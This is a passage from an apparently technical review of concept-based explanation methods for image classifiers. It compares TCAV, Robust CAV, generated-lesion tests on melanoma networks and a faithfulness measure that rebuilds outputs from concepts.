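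This agrees with the rankings in Goyal and colleagues' tables, even though the two papers give quite different impressions of TCAV. In these artificial settings, the score ranked networks well by how much they relied on a concept. Removing a pasted dog also restores an ordinary photograph, so in this test the edited image is more natural than the original.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks that classified dog breeds and X-rays of hands and knees relied on a planted signal. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared in the training images of one class. The researchers added it to clean images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as reliant if more than 85% of these images switched to the class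 with the signal, and as normal if fewer than 10% did so for any signal.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only other concepts, the scores of networks that relied on one of these features were statistically indistinguishable from those of normal networks. An auditor who doesn't think to test for a hospital tag would therefore not find it.

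Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV rarely raised false alarms in normal networks, which seems to contradict the score of 1.0 for an unused colour. This is likely because colour and orientation were correlated in the pictures of bars, whereas a network never trained on tagged images has nothing that a tag vector could be confused with. But balanced data don't always prevent false alarms. Goyal and colleagues report that TCAV gave colour no importance when both colours were equally common in each class, whereas Schrouff and colleagues got significant scores for colour at two of three layers in a similar test.

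Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a network for use, from 1 to 5. Only people who had TCAV scores and had been warned which signals to look for rejected the reliant network, with a median rating of 2. However, they also rated the normal network low, with a median of 3. Among people who had TCAV scores but no warning, the medians were 3 for the reliant network and 4 for the normal one. The gap was one point in both groups, so the warning may have made people more critical in general instead of helping them read the scores.

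### Which images are most sensitive?

All these tests compare networks or classes, but an auditor may also want to know which individual predictions depend on a concept. Pfau and colleagues built two benchmarks for this.

The first benchmark replaces the surfaces of clothes in small pictures with textures. In the training data, all T-shirts have spirals and all other shirts have zigzags. The benchmark measures a network's true sensitivity to zigzags by blending 10% of a zigzag texture into a spiral T-shirt and recording how the prediction changes. The second benchmark uses images of lymph node tissue. It raises the contrast of cancerous tissue in the training images, so that contrast becomes a clue, and then measures how the prediction changes when an image's contrast is altered by a barely visible 3%.

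Robust CAV recalculates the output after a finite step, while TCAV uses the derivative. A comparison of the two checked whether each method correctly predicted which image in every pair was more sensitive. Guessing would be right half of the time. Robust CAV was right for 64% of pairs of clothes images and 92% of pairs of tissue images, while TCAV was right for 53% and 45%.

The 45% comes from the layer where TCAV did worst. The results for tissue at four layers, from early to late, are less one-sided.

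| Layer | Robust CAV | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 92% | 45% |
| Mixed 5c | 89% | 68% |
| Mixed 6d | 83% | 69% |
| Mixed 7b | 91% | 70% |

Robust CAV is better at every layer, but part of its advantage may be unrelated to the concept. The scores are checked against a change in probability. With two classes, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between the logits changes the probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$, so the same $\delta$ has about 25 times as much effect at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.99$. Robust CAV includes this factor because it compares probabilities, while conceptual sensitivity, as Kim and colleagues define it, is a derivative of the logit and leaves it out. Robust CAV could order many pairs correctly just because the network is more certain about some images than others.

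This can't be the whole explanation. Vectors fitted to shuffled labels would have the same advantage, but Pfau and colleagues found that the real vector did significantly better on the tissue images. Differentiating the probability instead of the logit would make the comparison with TCAV fairer.

Changing the contrast is a very clean edit because it leaves every shape where it was. The blended textures are less natural, because no T-shirt in the training data combined spirals and zigzags. Pfau and colleagues trained the clothing network with mixup, which blends pairs of training images. This probably makes the network's response to the blended textures more regular, but also makes the network less typical of ordinary classifiers. Even so, Robust CAV worked at only two layers of this network, and an auditor could not identify those layers without edited images.

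### Melanoma classifiers and generated lesions

No simple formula can add abnormal blood vessels to a photograph of a mole, so Rahman and colleagues trained a diffusion model to generate images of skin lesions. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image step by step. Theirs has a setting for each of the seven features on a checklist that dermatologists use. They raised one setting from 0 to 1 while keeping the other six, the starting noise and the intended average colour fixed, and measured how much the melanoma logit changed.

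At first, about 80% of the generated images had colours outside the normal range for real photographs. Adjusting the starting noise reduced this to between 7% and 13%. A harder problem was that each setting changed more than one feature. A separate model, trained on expert labels, rated the changes in the images. Only four of the seven settings affected their own feature more than any other setting did: pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and regression structures (areas where part of the lesion has faded). Even among these, the pigmentation setting raised the "blue-whitish veil" rating by 7.2 standard deviations and the pigmentation rating by only 3.2.

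Other image generators have the same problem. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes single edits that changed hair colour, gender and makeup together. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) accepts an edit only if it changes the intended region enough and changes little outside it. This check would not help separate pigmentation from veil, because both can cover the same part of a lesion.

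Nobody knows which features a melanoma classifier uses, so Rahman and colleagues trained control classifiers to detect one known feature each. A method passes a control if it identifies that feature as the most influential. They wrote each pass rule into their code before running the test it applied to.

The first attempt to make a control for the veil used a classifier trained to separate the quarter of images with the highest veil ratings from the quarter with the lowest. It failed because hardly any images show a veil, and the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in blood vessels. The generated images showed that the classifier responded strongly to blood vessels and pigmentation, which may well have been correct. TCAV passed this control, but its concept set came from the same flawed ratings.

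The next controls paired each image rated high for one feature with an image rated low for it but similarly for the other six. One set used ratings from the model that had also labelled the generator's training images, and another used ratings from the separate model. The second set had too few pairs to test regression structures.

| Method | Controls passed, first ratings | Controls passed, second ratings |
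|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| Linear fit of the logit to feature ratings | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| TCAV, the researchers' version | 11 of 16 | not tested |
| TCAV, Captum's version | 0 of 3 | not tested |

TCAV's result depends heavily on the type of network. It failed all four controls built on a vision transformer, which is not a convolutional network, but passed 11 of the 12 built on ResNet-50. On the networks in which researchers most often use concept vectors, it did almost as well as the generated images. Captum's version used only the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, after which the rest of the network is affine. Across all its runs, nearly 96% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1, which makes it hard to tell which feature matters most.

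The controls are also easy in one respect, because matching the pairs removes most of the correlation between features that caused TCAV's error about the coloured bars. The linear fit, which relates the logit to feature ratings on real photographs, passed every control but gave different results from the generated images on the real melanoma classifiers. It ranked blood vessels first and suggested that regression structures lowered the melanoma logit, whereas in the generated images pigmentation had the largest effect and regression structures raised the logit. Passing the controls therefore did not show which method to trust when features occur together.

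Rahman and colleagues also trained classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels. The largest effect in the first of these was 2.3% as large as in a typical melanoma classifier, well below their preset limit of 25%. But this classifier's logits hardly varied between images. Dividing each classifier's largest effect by the standard deviation of its logits raises the 2.3% to 47%.

Across 18 classifiers trained on random labels, 13% of the tests for individual features were significantly positive, and four of the classifiers would have passed as detectors of pigmentation. These responses may be real, because a network trained on random labels still calculates something from the image, and darkening a lesion may change the result. But they show that a significant response to a feature isn't enough to conclude that the network learned to associate that feature with melanoma.

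The size of the response is more informative. The pigmentation setting raised the logit in all 15 classifiers trained on one collection of melanoma images and in all six trained on another, by averages of 3.12 and 4.01 respectively. In six classifiers from the first group, the average effect was 1.01 standard deviations of the logit, compared with 0.23 in the networks trained on shuffled labels. The effect of regression structures did not carry over to the second collection.

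It is less certain what the pigmentation setting measures. A later analysis split its effect according to what had changed in the images. Overall colour accounted for 0.38 to 1.40 logits, about as much as pigmentation itself, while the veil accounted for at most 18% of the effect. These changes explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the logit. In the blood vessel setting, the vessels raised the logit by 0.40 to 1.25, but other, unintended changes lowered it by 0.12 to 0.77. An auditor who looked only at the total effect, which averaged 0.29, could miss that the networks respond to blood vessels.

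The generated lesions are also not very realistic, judging by the classifiers' scores. Given one melanoma and one benign lesion, the classifiers gave the melanoma the higher score 87% to 91% of the time with real photographs, but only 63% to 68% with generated images. Each control could also have learned something that usually accompanies the feature it was trained to detect. The second set of ratings reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because both rating models learned from the same images.

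### Rebuilding the output from the concepts

Edits can be avoided altogether if the question is whether an explanation accounts for the network's output. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a 2026 conference paper, test methods that find their own concepts, such as CRAFT. These methods give each class $i$ a few concepts, each with an importance $\alpha_{ik}$. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a reader should be able to multiply the amount of each concept in an image by its importance and add up the results:

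$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, r_{ik}(a),$$

where $r_{ik}(a)$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the activation $a$. They compare the rebuilt logits $\hat y_i$ with the real ones. They also convert both to probabilities and calculate

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|,$$

averaged over images, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two have nothing in common.

The measure itself was tested on explanations of known quality. The last layer's own weights give a perfect explanation, with an error of 0. Using random importances raised the error to 0.862, and using random concepts as well raised it to 0.883. Two older measures failed this test. One gave a perfect score even with random importances, because it never uses them. With a version of the other, the rebuilt output had the same top class as the network's output for 9% of images under the perfect explanation and 98% under the completely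 random one. This can happen because the measure trains an additional small network to recover the output, and that network can compensate for a meaningless explanation.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on a ResNet-50 that classifies objects, with five concepts per class. The best, a sparse autoencoder, had an error of 0.195. CRAFT's error was 0.878, about the same as for random concepts, although its rebuilt output had the same top class as the network's output for 91% of images.

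CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which have no sign, so there is little reason to expect a sum weighted by them to match a logit. The high error is a good reason not to add them up, but it doesn't show that CRAFT ranks concepts incorrectly. The earlier experiment that removed concepts in order of importance suggests that its ranking is useful.

Kumar and Ahuja object to such removal experiments because it is unclear how to delete a concept completely without affecting other concepts, and because the altered activations may be unlike any that real images produce. Their measure avoids both problems by using only real images and the network's actual outputs. But it covers only the final linear layer, and a perfect score doesn't guarantee that people can understand the concepts, since the weights that make up the perfect explanation needn't correspond to anything with a name.

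A simpler check is to see whether the concepts are in the image at all. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) found that the concepts rated most important in explanations of bird classifiers were often missing from the image. A high score for "yellow beak" therefore may not mean that the network found a yellow beak, though the absence of a feature can also influence an output.

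Neither check can separate concepts that always occur together, such as stripes and a watermark that appears on every zebra photograph and nowhere else. Erasing the watermark from a few photographs would show which one the network uses.
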